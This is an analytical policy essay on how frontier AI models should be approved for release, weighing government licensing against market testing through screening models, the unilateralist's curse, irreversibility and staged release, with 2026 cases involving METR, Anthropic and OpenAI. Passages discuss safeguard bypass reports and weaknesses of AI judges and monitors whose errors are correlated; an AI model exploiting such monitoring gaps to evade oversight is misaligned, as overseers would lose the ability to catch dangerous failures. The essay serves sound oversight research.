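On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

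Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, because a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research would be valuable to a competitor. But a company that simply wanted to protect its lead might make the same redactions, and outsiders can't judge which motive mattered more without seeing the evidence. They must rely on METR's judgement. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the independence of outside evaluators, some of whom take fees from the companies they assess.

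A public authority could do better here by reading the full evidence in confidence, comparing it with evidence from other developers, and acting on it without passing the details to competitors.

The second dispute concerned employees. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

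The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to be able to protect its secrets, including from well-meaning staff. But other employees will judge from the dismissals how much they can safely tell an outside evaluator. The three researchers wrote that they feared messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Only weeks earlier, Rai had reported that OpenAI would support giving independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees.

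California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report certain serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. The law doesn't list private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who thinks a danger is serious has firmer protection when reporting it to a government office than to METR, even if METR would understand the problem better.

### The authority's own incentives

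Officials also have careers and reputations to protect, and they can expect more blame for approving a dangerous model than for refusing a safe one, because the victims of a false approval are easier to see. Suppose the blame is A for a false approval and R for a false refusal. An official who wants to minimise expected blame should refuse any model whose probability of being dangerous is above R / (A + R). If A is nine times R, that threshold is 10 per cent.

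This may be the right policy. If a bad release would do nine times as much harm as a needless refusal, society should want the same threshold, and for a biological weapon the ratio could be far higher. But officials may apply that threshold to all failures, including ones a developer could repair in an afternoon.

Fear of blame gives the licensing authority good reason to search for failures before it approves a model. After approval, the same fear discourages searching, because each new failure suggests that the authority made a mistake. A separate office should therefore look for failures after release.

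*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Large developers can afford compliance staff, supply much of the regulator's expertise and may later hire its officials. A captured regulator might not search their models thoroughly, while setting requirements that smaller firms can't afford. That would also weaken market testing by leaving fewer rivals to expose the large firms' mistakes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption. He also said the companies seemed to want barriers against challengers.

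The Chicago economists' less cynical explanation is that a firm may want common rules because they let it spend more on safety without falling behind, according to UChicago Harris. Lobbying for regulation is therefore poor evidence of whether a firm wants to improve safety or hold back newcomers. It is more useful to check whether the proposed rules' costs grow with a model's danger or fall mainly on newcomers.

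An authority can also punish a company that politicians dislike. In September 2026 President Trump publicly belittled the push by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow frontier development, and called existential fears about AI "a hoax". If a government in such a dispute also uses a secret standard to decide which models can be released, a company it refuses cannot show whether the refusal was based on test results or politics.

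This could discourage reporting even if officials behave properly. Anthropic lost the right to offer Mythos to the public about two months after announcing the model's hacking abilities. Whatever the government's reasons, another developer might decide to say less about what it finds.

Defenders of licensing can answer much of this by proposing published criteria, a right of appeal and fixed deadlines. If the authority publishes the standard for passing and gives written reasons for its decisions, a refused developer can compare its results with those of firms that passed.

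Appeals have to be quick, since a model may be obsolete before a two-year court case ends. They also tend to favour approval, because a refused developer will appeal, but the people a dangerous model might harm usually don't know there is anything to challenge. Letting outside researchers contest an approval would make the process more balanced.

A deadline limits invisible delay, but its effect depends on what happens when time runs out. If the developer may then release the model, it gains by answering the authority's questions slowly, and an understaffed office will let some models through without proper review. If the model stays on hold, the deadline does little to hurry the officials. One solution is to pause the deadline while the authority waits for the developer, and otherwise allow extensions only for a specific concern that the authority has stated in writing.

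## How separate judgements become one release decision

Under licensing, a model needs approval from both its developer and the authority. In a market, the developer's approval is enough, and if one developer decides against releasing a model, another may still sell a similar one. The two arrangements would therefore lead to different mistakes even if everyone involved were equally skilled and honest.

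### Two screeners

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1984) studied the simplest version of this difference. Two screeners judge each project, and both sometimes get it wrong. In a *polyarchy*, they are independent firms, and a project goes ahead if either approves, because one can take up a project the other has turned down. In a *hierarchy*, they are two levels of a bureaucracy, and a project goes ahead only if both approve.

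Suppose each screener approves a project with probability p, whatever the other thinks. A polyarchy rejects the project only if both screeners do, so it approves with probability:

1 − (1 − p)² = p(2 − p)

A hierarchy approves with probability p². A polyarchy's probability is higher by 2p(1 − p), the chance that the screeners disagree. Unless the screeners are perfect, a polyarchy therefore makes more false approvals and fewer false rejections than a hierarchy.

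Suppose a screener of AI models passes 90 per cent of sound models and 10 per cent of dangerous ones.

| | Sound models released | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 90% | 10% |
| Polyarchy | 99% | 19% |
| Hierarchy | 81% | 1% |

### Which arrangement does better

The choice matters only for models that the screeners disagree about. Let a be the share of models that are sound, G the gain from releasing a sound one and L the loss from releasing a dangerous one. A screener passes a sound model with probability p₁ and a dangerous one with probability p₂. For each model that comes up, the polyarchy's extra releases bring an expected gain of 2a·G·p₁(1 − p₁) and an expected loss of 2(1 − a)·L·p₂(1 − p₂). After cancelling the 2s, the polyarchy does better if:

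a·G·p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a)·L·p₂(1 − p₂)

With the numbers in the table, p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) are both 0.09, so they cancel too. If 99 per cent of models are sound, the hierarchy does better when L is more than 99 times G. Out of 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous, the polyarchy would release on average about 980 sound models and 1.9 dangerous ones, and the hierarchy about 802 sound models and 0.1 dangerous ones. Requiring the second approval would prevent about 1.8 dangerous releases and hold back about 178 sound models.

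That trade-off is well worth making if the danger is a pathogen, but not if it is a chatbot that invents references. If testing improved so that each screener passed only 1 per cent of dangerous models, the hierarchy would do better only when L was more than 900 times G.

Sah and Stiglitz leaned towards polyarchies, and thought the conditions that favour them were more plausible. In one version of their model, a few extremely bad projects even strengthen the case for a polyarchy. But they assume that screeners are less likely to approve worse projects. This is reasonable for business plans, since a terrible plan usually looks worse than a mediocre one. It may not hold for AI models, because one that can help make a pathogen may look just like one that can't until somebody asks it the right question.

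In a model where screeners choose how strict to be, firms in a polyarchy set a higher standard than bureaus in a hierarchy, because each firm knows that the other has already turned down some of the projects it sees. An AI developer could likewise become less careful if it expected a government test to catch its mistakes, which would undo some of the benefit of licensing.

The other half of this result applies less well to AI, because developers don't evaluate models that other developers have rejected. Sah and Stiglitz's firms also bear the losses from their own bad projects, but they still may not choose the standard that is best for the whole economy, a problem Sah and Stiglitz call a selection externality. A developer whose model harms outsiders has even less reason to choose that standard.

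### Committees, cost and delay

Requiring two approvals out of two is only one possible rule. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) covers any number of screeners and any number of required approvals. With five independent screeners, each as good as those in the table, a rule requiring at least three approvals would release 99.1 per cent of sound models and 0.9 per cent of dangerous ones. Both figures are better than those for the two-screener polyarchy or hierarchy.

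The best rule for five screeners depends on the stakes. If 99 per cent of models are sound, the authority should require three approvals when L is between 11 and 891 times G, four when it is between 891 and about 72,000 times G, and all five above that. The authority could therefore use a majority vote for ordinary faults and require unanimity for a few grave ones.

Enough independent screeners would make almost no mistakes, but each evaluation costs money. Every committee member examines every model, whereas the second screener in a hierarchy examines only the models that the first one passed. With these numbers, the hierarchy needs about 1.9 evaluations per model and the polyarchy about 1.1.

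The hierarchy is also the slowest, because its evaluations come one after another. *Certified Safe* proposes testing while training continues, which would reduce that delay, but the authority would then test some models that the developer later abandons.

### When any one of many can act

For N developers, the polyarchy formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If five developers have similar dangerous models and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing its own, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent. With ten developers, it is 65 per cent.

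Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It can arise even without greed. In their model, everyone wants to act only if acting would be good for all, and people underestimate the benefits as often as they overestimate them, but the most optimistic person decides whether the action happens. If an action would do one unit of harm and people's estimates are typically off by one unit, then with four people there is about an even chance that at least one goes ahead.

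One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. His decision alone was enough to bring them there, even though many other people could have brought rabbits and had not.

The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, as permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. If a model needed licences from five national authorities, and each independently passed 90 per cent of sound models, at least one authority would reject 41 per cent of sound models.

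### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

Under *collective deliberation*, people share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This might work for five developers who know each other, if competition law lets them talk. It fails if a developer doesn't know who else has a similar model, or if the evidence is dangerous to share. People may also still disagree after seeing the same facts.

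In the *meta-rationality* approach, each person takes into account that their decision matters only if everyone else has decided against acting. A sensible bidder at an auction does something similar, because the winner is often the person who has most overestimated the prize. In one of the paper's examples, a person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above zero. If two people could act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four could, at least 1. The approach needs no communication, but each person has to know roughly how many others could act.

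Under *moral deference*, people keep their own opinions but accept somebody else's decision. They might follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would agree. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. A conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines the next year.

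Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. This is a useful argument for licensing, since the authority would not have to be wiser than the developers. If it had the same 10 per cent chance as each developer of wrongly approving a model, and made one decision for all five similar models, the chance of a dangerous release would fall from 41 per cent to at most 10 per cent.

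A vote among developers would be a weaker safeguard. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those able to act leaves out anyone who chose not to acquire the ability because they thought it was a bad idea, as well as the people the decision affects. A vote among frontier developers would therefore exclude companies that chose not to build frontier models for safety reasons, and nearly all of the public.

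The main objection Bostrom and colleagues consider is that progress often comes from people who defy the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history that exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They reply that people may remember defiance more when it turns out well, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that people in the past deferred too much to authority, so a bias towards acting alone may have been a useful correction. They accept that their principle could make things worse in a group that already has a strong bias against acting.

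This objection is not very persuasive about releases, because frontier developers have commercial reasons to release models and don't seem too reluctant to do so. It is much more persuasive about reporting failures. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous should be able to say so even if every colleague disagrees, though that freedom need not extend to publishing the exact wording of a safeguard bypass.

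### Screeners who make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume that screeners' errors are independent. Suppose the second screener copies the first half the time and judges independently otherwise. The hierarchy then releases 85.5 per cent of sound models and 5.5 per cent of dangerous ones, up from 1 per cent. The polyarchy releases 94.5 per cent of sound models and 14.5 per cent of dangerous ones. The hierarchy still does better only when L is more than 99 times G, but the benefit of choosing the better structure is smaller.

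Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extended Sah and Stiglitz's model to cover shared errors and tested it on 174,384 verdicts from 28 language models. The models approved or rejected cases in four subjects, including fact-checking and code review. Asking one model the same question three times and taking the majority answer was hardly better than asking it once.

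Different models helped more, but far less than independent ones would have. Li and Hai measured correlations between open-weight models from different families. If each judge is right 80 per cent of the time, most of these correlations imply that a majority vote would still make between 21 and 90 per cent as many errors as one judge, however many judges took part.

Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the judges' errors coincide more on dangerous models than on safe ones, unanimity may mean that they all missed the same problem. An authority that requires unanimity could then release dangerous models with too much confidence.

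Li and Hai then compared ways to set the number of votes required for approval. About four fifths of the total improvement over a simple majority came from basing that number on the relative severity of false approvals and false rejections. The rest came from allowing for errors that voters had in common. An authority should therefore probably decide first how much worse a false approval is than a false rejection. However, the comparison used benchmark questions with known answers, and nobody has a comparable set of release decisions to learn from.

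Government testers can share blind spots too. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested a Chinese model using ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Joint testing saves effort and makes results easier to compare, but if the benchmark leaves out an attack method, both institutes will miss it.

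Hossain and colleagues suggest checking AI judges on a small set of trusted examples to see which mistakes the judges share. A licensing authority could test its evaluators the same way, by giving them models in which it had planted flaws.

### Developers who judge their own models

If an AI developer wrongly holds back a sound model, the public gets something similar only if a rival has built it. The market therefore corrects fewer false rejections than Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, where a project rejected by one firm can be accepted by another. The market still produces false approvals when several developers build similar dangerous models, which is the situation described by the unilateralist's curse.

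A developer also stands to gain from approving its own product, so its mistakes are likely to favour release. If commercial pressure raised each developer's chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model from 10 to 30 per cent, the chance of at least one such release among five developers would rise from 41 to 83 per cent.

Developers can reduce this risk internally. Sah and Stiglitz describe an economy of many firms as a "polyarchy of hierarchies", since each firm has its own chain of approval. If each of the five developers had a second, independent reviewer who caught 90 per cent of dangerous models, the 41 per cent would fall to about 5 per cent. An outside authority with the same error rate would do equally well if it tested each model separately. But an internal reviewer works for the company and probably uses its methods, so an outside authority can more easily be independent.

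### Developers outside the country

A national licence binds only the developers that the country can control. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if everyone follows their own national law, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, because the most optimistic government is the most likely to allow an action.

Suppose a national authority has reduced the risk from five domestic developers to 5 per cent. One foreign developer with a similar model and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing it would raise the total to 14 per cent. Five such developers would raise it to 44 per cent, slightly more than the original risk from the domestic developers.

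Events in June 2026 partly tested this. The American order that cut off Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came on 12 June, and four days later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

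GLM-5.2 was therefore not a full replacement for Mythos, and the order could still delay access to the strongest abilities. The delay was shorter for some abilities than for others. By August, the next version, GLM-5.3, scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on a test of finding software flaws (84.5 per cent against 83.8) but much lower at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4 per cent against 78.0), according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

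Whether a few months' delay is useful depends on who can use the time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model of open-weight releases and finds that restricting a model delays only people who can't get similar abilities elsewhere. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, the restriction gives attackers an advantage. Immediate release isn't necessarily best, though, because it also helps casual criminals who would not have found a substitute. Giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is one way to make the delay more useful.

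### Many searchers, one veto

Sah and Stiglitz (1988) assume that screeners tell each other only whether they approve, because sharing everything they know would be impractical. People who search for failures can often share their evidence too. A tester who finds a safeguard bypass can give the authority the prompt and the model's answer, and the authority can try the prompt itself instead of counting votes. Many independent parties can therefore look for failures while one body decides what to do about them.

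Searching for flaws and deciding on a release need different arrangements. A search succeeds if anyone finds the flaw, so several independent searchers are much more likely to succeed than one, as the earlier calculation showed. If one authority did all the searching, it would miss more flaws, and its veto would not help with those. But one careless developer is enough for an unsafe model to be released, which is a reason to let fewer people make that decision.

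More searchers also produce more false alarms. If 20 searchers each had a 3 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a sound model as dangerous, 46 per cent of sound models would receive at least one bad report. An authority that treated every report as a veto would soon stop most releases. The authority therefore has to reproduce each finding, judge how much harm the reported behaviour could do, and check whether models already on sale behave the same way.

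According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch without finding a bypass that worked broadly. Anthropic believed the order to withdraw the model was prompted by a single report of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

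The government's letter gave no details, so the government may have had better reasons than Anthropic knew of. But if Anthropic's account is right, the government treated one searcher's finding as decisive without showing that Fable was more dangerous than its competitors. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objects to the lack of a clear legal process based on technical facts.

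If only one authority can veto a release and it ignores a sound report, it makes no difference how many people found the flaw. The authority can also reduce the search for flaws by limiting who may see a model. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the unpublished White House framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the United States could lose the help of AISI, one of the most experienced testers.

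Several proposals from November 2026 separate the search for risks from the decision to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic under which registered outside evaluators would examine developers and report imminent grave risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only that department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Under a plan from the California governor's administration, described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed private bodies would do the testing and state officials could order an immediate halt, which the developer could then challenge in court.

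Anthropic's bill requires both the department and a judge to agree before a model is stopped. The model stays available if either is unconvinced, which makes the arrangement a polyarchy for releases. If each judged both dangerous and sound models correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, 19 per cent of dangerous models would stay in use, but only 1 per cent of sound ones would be taken off the market. Under California's plan, the officials' decision takes effect before a judge reviews it. A mistaken order therefore keeps a sound model off the market until the officials or a judge lift it, but a correct order prevents a dangerous model from doing further harm through the developer's service during the court case.

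## When a failure cannot be undone

Officials who wrongly halt a model can let it back onto the market. If they wrongly leave a dangerous model in use, they may be unable to undo the harm. The case for market testing mostly assumes that people can learn from a failure and put it right, which is true of lost repair requests but not of a pandemic.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

*Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, is a classic defence of learning from failure. Under *trial and error*, people try new things, see what goes wrong and correct it. Under *trial without error*, they may try something only after showing that it will do no harm. Wildavsky calls the ability to recover from surprises *resilience* and the attempt to prevent harm in advance *anticipation*. He thinks resilience usually makes people safer than anticipation does.

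*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) sets out the three principles behind this view. Nobody can be certain what a new technology will do. Safety and harm come from the same objects and actions, so a ban that removes some harm also removes some safety. And a system stays stable only if its parts take risks, much as an economy adapts because individual firms may fail.

Nuclear power illustrates the second principle. Nichols and Wildavsky point out in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each new safety device in a plant interacts with the other parts, sometimes in ways that create new threats. Similarly, a filter that stops an AI model from discussing software flaws also hinders the people who repair them.

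In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written just after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) argues that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first versions of a technology are rarely reliable, and with fewer trials, more of their errors go uncorrected. He adds that heavy precautions can make surprises worse. If only large organisations can afford the precautions, small ones drop out, and those that remain are likely to respond to a surprise in the same wrong way. A licence that only the biggest AI developers could obtain would raise the same concern.

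Wildavsky accepted prevention in some cases. The letter proposes guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they occur. Short reads the book as favoring prevention only when people can predict the danger and know what to do about it. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accept that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate difficulties from which they could not recover.

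A model's ability to help with a biological weapon arguably meets both of the book's conditions, because testers know which questions to ask and the developer can withhold or restrict the model. Loss of control over a very capable AI system probably meets neither condition yet.

Short accepts much of this but objects that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, often through monitoring that governments organised. Learning from error therefore depends partly on public bodies that look for hazards in advance. He also complains that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms without asking who receives them. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, is more sympathetic but notes that people are least willing to accept a technology that benefits many and ruins a few.

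### Bostrom's objection

Trial and error works only if someone is left to learn from the error. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defines an *existential risk* as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He writes that such risks leave "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

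Bostrom gives two more reasons why ordinary methods fail. First, people's habits and institutions developed in response to disasters that happened many times, such as plagues, earthquakes and wars, but nobody has yet seen an existential disaster. Second, everybody benefits when somebody reduces an existential risk, so markets may provide too little risk reduction, for the same reason that developers free-ride on one another's safety research.

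His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test. Some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but they had to rely on theory because they could not safely find out by trying.

Wildavsky and Bostrom disagree most about dangers that are both irreversible and hard to foresee. Under Wildavsky's conditions, people should rely on recovering from such dangers, but Bostrom argues that they could not recover. His argument is a strong reason not to rely on trial and error, but it does not show that prevention would work. A licensing authority that doesn't know which danger to look for could approve the fatal model even after a year of careful testing.

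Existential risks are only a small part of what people in this debate usually call irreversible harm. A pathogen that killed a million people would do irreversible harm, but the survivors could learn a great deal from the outbreak.

### What waiting is worth

Wildavsky's letter contains a good argument against extra caution. Someone who has weighed each outcome by its probability and severity has already taken the danger into account, so adding "let's be conservative" at the end counts the danger twice.

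Economists have a reason for delay that doesn't count the danger twice, which they call *quasi-option value*. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (1974). The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes it as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. It requires uncertainty, an irreversible step, and something to learn while waiting. It can be a reason to wait even for people who don't mind risk.

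Suppose a model would yield benefits of 10 in each of two periods. It has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden flaw that would cause harm of 120 once the model is released, and nothing done afterwards could reduce that harm. Releasing it now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 120 = 8 on average.

Now suppose the authority waits one period, and testing reveals the flaw if there is one. In nine cases out of ten, the model is sound and yields 10 in the second period. In the tenth case, the model is flawed and nobody releases it. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is better than releasing now, even though it gives up half the benefits of a sound model.

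If only use can reveal the flaw, the authority learns nothing by waiting. Releasing the model in the second period would be worth 10 − 12 = −2, so the authority would never release it, and waiting is worth 0.

| | Testing reveals the flaw | Only use reveals the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 8 | 8 |
| Wait one period | 9 | 0 |

The quasi-option value in the first column is 1, the difference between the value of waiting and that of the best choice the authority could commit to today. It grows with the possible loss. Waiting is worth 9 however large the loss would be, because the flaw never reaches the public, whereas releasing now is worth 20 minus a tenth of the loss. Waiting is therefore better once the loss exceeds 110.

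The value of waiting also depends on how good the test is. If testing has a chance t of revealing the flaw, and the authority releases every model that passes, waiting is worth 11t − 2. It beats immediate release only if t is above 91 per cent. Few tests of frontier models are likely to catch a flaw that reliably when nobody has described it beforehand. If the loss were 1,000, though, immediate release would be worth −80, and even a mediocre test would be better than none.

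### How fast to adopt AI

Two economic models of AI adoption lead to nearly opposite conclusions, and the example helps explain why. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. They conclude that adoption should be gradual and typically speed up over time.

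In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows whether a disaster will come. If it does, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it was clear that the models harmed learning. The damage in a sector increases with the technology's capability.

People learn about the danger simply because time passes. Let μ be the initial probability that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive. After t years without one, the probability has fallen to:

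μe^(−λt) / (1 − μ + μe^(−λt))

In an example from a 2023 draft of the paper, μ is 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average. By this formula, the probability falls to 8.4 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3.3 per cent after 40. Half the sectors could not switch back, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. The best policy starts with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage. It takes about 40 years to cover the whole economy if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

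Acemoglu and Lensman argue that, surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly. Their reasons are that faster growth also makes the possible damage grow faster, and that when benefits are growing quickly, a short delay loses little of their long-run value. They call the work a first attempt and say the true parameter values are very uncertain.

Private firms in the model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let other sectors adopt it freely. A licence that limits where a developer may offer its AI model could work similarly.

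Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that much depends on the assumption that people learn while they wait. In his two-period model, they learn only through use. The chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so it is zero if nobody adopts it.

Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage in each period if AI is harmful, and μ the probability that it is. The damage is larger than the benefit, so everyone would give AI up if they knew it was harmful and could still do so. Leaving out the discount that Gans applies to the future, full adoption in the first period is worth:

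b − μd + (1 − μ)b

Suppose the benefit b is 10 per period, the damage d from harmful AI is 30, and the probability μ that AI is harmful is 35 per cent. Adopting AI loses 0.5 on average in the first period, so nobody would adopt it if they could not learn from the trial. But the trial shows whether AI is harmful, and people continue only if it is safe, so the second period is worth 6.5 on average. Over both periods, adopting is worth 6 on average.

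If adoption is irreversible, full adoption loses 0.5 in both periods, but a partial trial can still be worthwhile. With these numbers, the best choice is to adopt in about 46 per cent of the economy at first and extend it if no harm appears. This plan is worth about 1. The benefit of learning is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share that adopts first. It is zero if nobody adopts at first, because nobody learns anything, or if everybody does, because it is then too late to use what they learn.

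Gans compares the best speed of adoption with the best speed if people could not learn at all. Here an optimist is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

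The two economic models therefore differ mainly in how people learn about risks. Gans thinks laboratory results carry over well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials do, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to it. This fits the distinction drawn earlier from Hayek's discovery argument. Acemoglu and Lensman's account is closer to the truth for an ability in the AI model itself, such as knowledge of pathogens, while Gans's is closer for a clash between an AI model and one office's habits.

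In both models, however, the damage depends on how widely people have adopted AI, so neither covers a harm that a single user can cause alone.

Gans also wants governments to support a variety of AI designs. A regulator who learns that the dominant design is harmful can do little if there is no alternative. His example is nuclear power, an industry that became tied to early choices made more for military needs than for safety or efficiency.

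### Approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models learning both before and after a product's release. Evidence about the product arrives gradually, and an ideal planner sets three levels of confidence that it is good, for example 20, 40 and 80 per cent. The planner abandons testing if confidence falls to the lowest level, releases the product if confidence reaches the highest, and withdraws it if confidence later falls back to the middle level.

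In the model, an unregulated firm releases the product immediately and never withdraws it, because it earns the same whether or not the product harms other people. Henry and colleagues compare three ways to change this: making the firm pay for harm, ordering withdrawal when bad news accumulates, and requiring approval before release.

If a good product brings other people no benefit beyond what the firm earns, full liability is enough, since the firm's gains and losses match society's. If it brings others large benefits, as a vaccine does, liability discourages firms from testing useful products, so an authority should drop liability and set lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal. When the benefits to others are moderate, the authority should apply the ideal standards and use liability to discourage too much experimentation.

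A useful AI model also benefits many people who do not pay its developer, so the result seems to favor lenient licensing, but only if withdrawing the model would end the harm. An authority can approve a product on modest evidence if it can stop the damage later. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the middle level of confidence has no practical meaning, and the authority has to exercise all its caution when deciding whether to approve the model. Liability is also inadequate when the damage exceeds everything the developer owns.

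In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study an intermediate case, in which the facts emerge only through use and reversal is possible but costly. They work out when a regulator should promise not to reconsider its decision. Such a promise would be hard to defend for an AI model that its developer can still switch off.

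### Staged release

A staged release is meant to let a developer learn from use while limiting harm. In the earlier example, suppose the developer gives the model to 5 per cent of users in the first period, their use is certain to reveal the flaw, and harm is proportional to use. The first period then yields 0.5 in benefits and 0.1 × 0.05 × 120 = 0.6 in expected harm. In the second period the developer offers the model to everyone if it is sound and withdraws it otherwise, which adds 9 in expected benefits. The net total is 8.9, almost as good as with a perfect laboratory test.

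Staging helps most when the possible loss is large. If the flaw can be found only through use, releasing the model to everyone at once is worthwhile only when the loss is below 200, while a staged release is worthwhile up to a loss of 1,900.

If a single use can cause the full loss, staged release becomes the worst of the three options. The first stage then carries an expected loss of 12 instead of 0.6, and the total becomes 0.5 − 12 + 9 = −2.5. Never releasing the model is worth 0, and releasing it to everybody at once is still worth 8, because it runs the same danger for 20 times the benefit in the first period. With a loss above 200, releasing to everybody at once is also worse than never releasing, and the only safe way to learn is to test before anyone outside has access.

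The example also assumes that 5 per cent of users are certain to reveal the flaw. If they had an even chance of doing so, and the developer released the model to everyone unless the flaw appeared, the proportional case would be worth 3.7 instead of 8.9, which is less than the value of an immediate full release. Finding very rare failures takes many users, and a stage that includes a few dozen companies may produce too little use to find them.

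The choice of early users matters as much as their number. Careful partners, like those who first received GPT-5.6 or Mythos, lower the risk of misuse but reveal less about it, since people selected because they would never build a weapon are unlikely to discover that the model would help them build one.

A developer cannot stage the release of a model's weights by first giving them to a few people, since any recipient can pass on a copy. It can still offer the model on its own computers for some months before publishing the weights.

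### What gives warning

An irreversible failure is easier to prevent if smaller ones come first. A *near miss* is an event that could have done serious harm but did not. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three safeguards all fail, and each fails independently 10 per cent of the time. On average, all three fail in 1 case out of 1,000 and exactly two fail in 27, so there are 27 near misses for each catastrophe. People who study these near misses have a good chance of acting in time.

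If the safeguards share a weakness and always fail together, there are no near misses. Wildavsky's argument for backup systems depends on their failing independently, and Short considers this condition critical. A developer that uses one AI model to write answers, a copy to check them and another copy to monitor the checker may have fewer independent safeguards than it thinks.

Near misses also have little effect on a market. They give nobody a reason to sue, because nobody was harmed, and customers may never hear about them. California's reporting law leaves out most near misses. How much warning to expect depends on what makes the failure irreversible.

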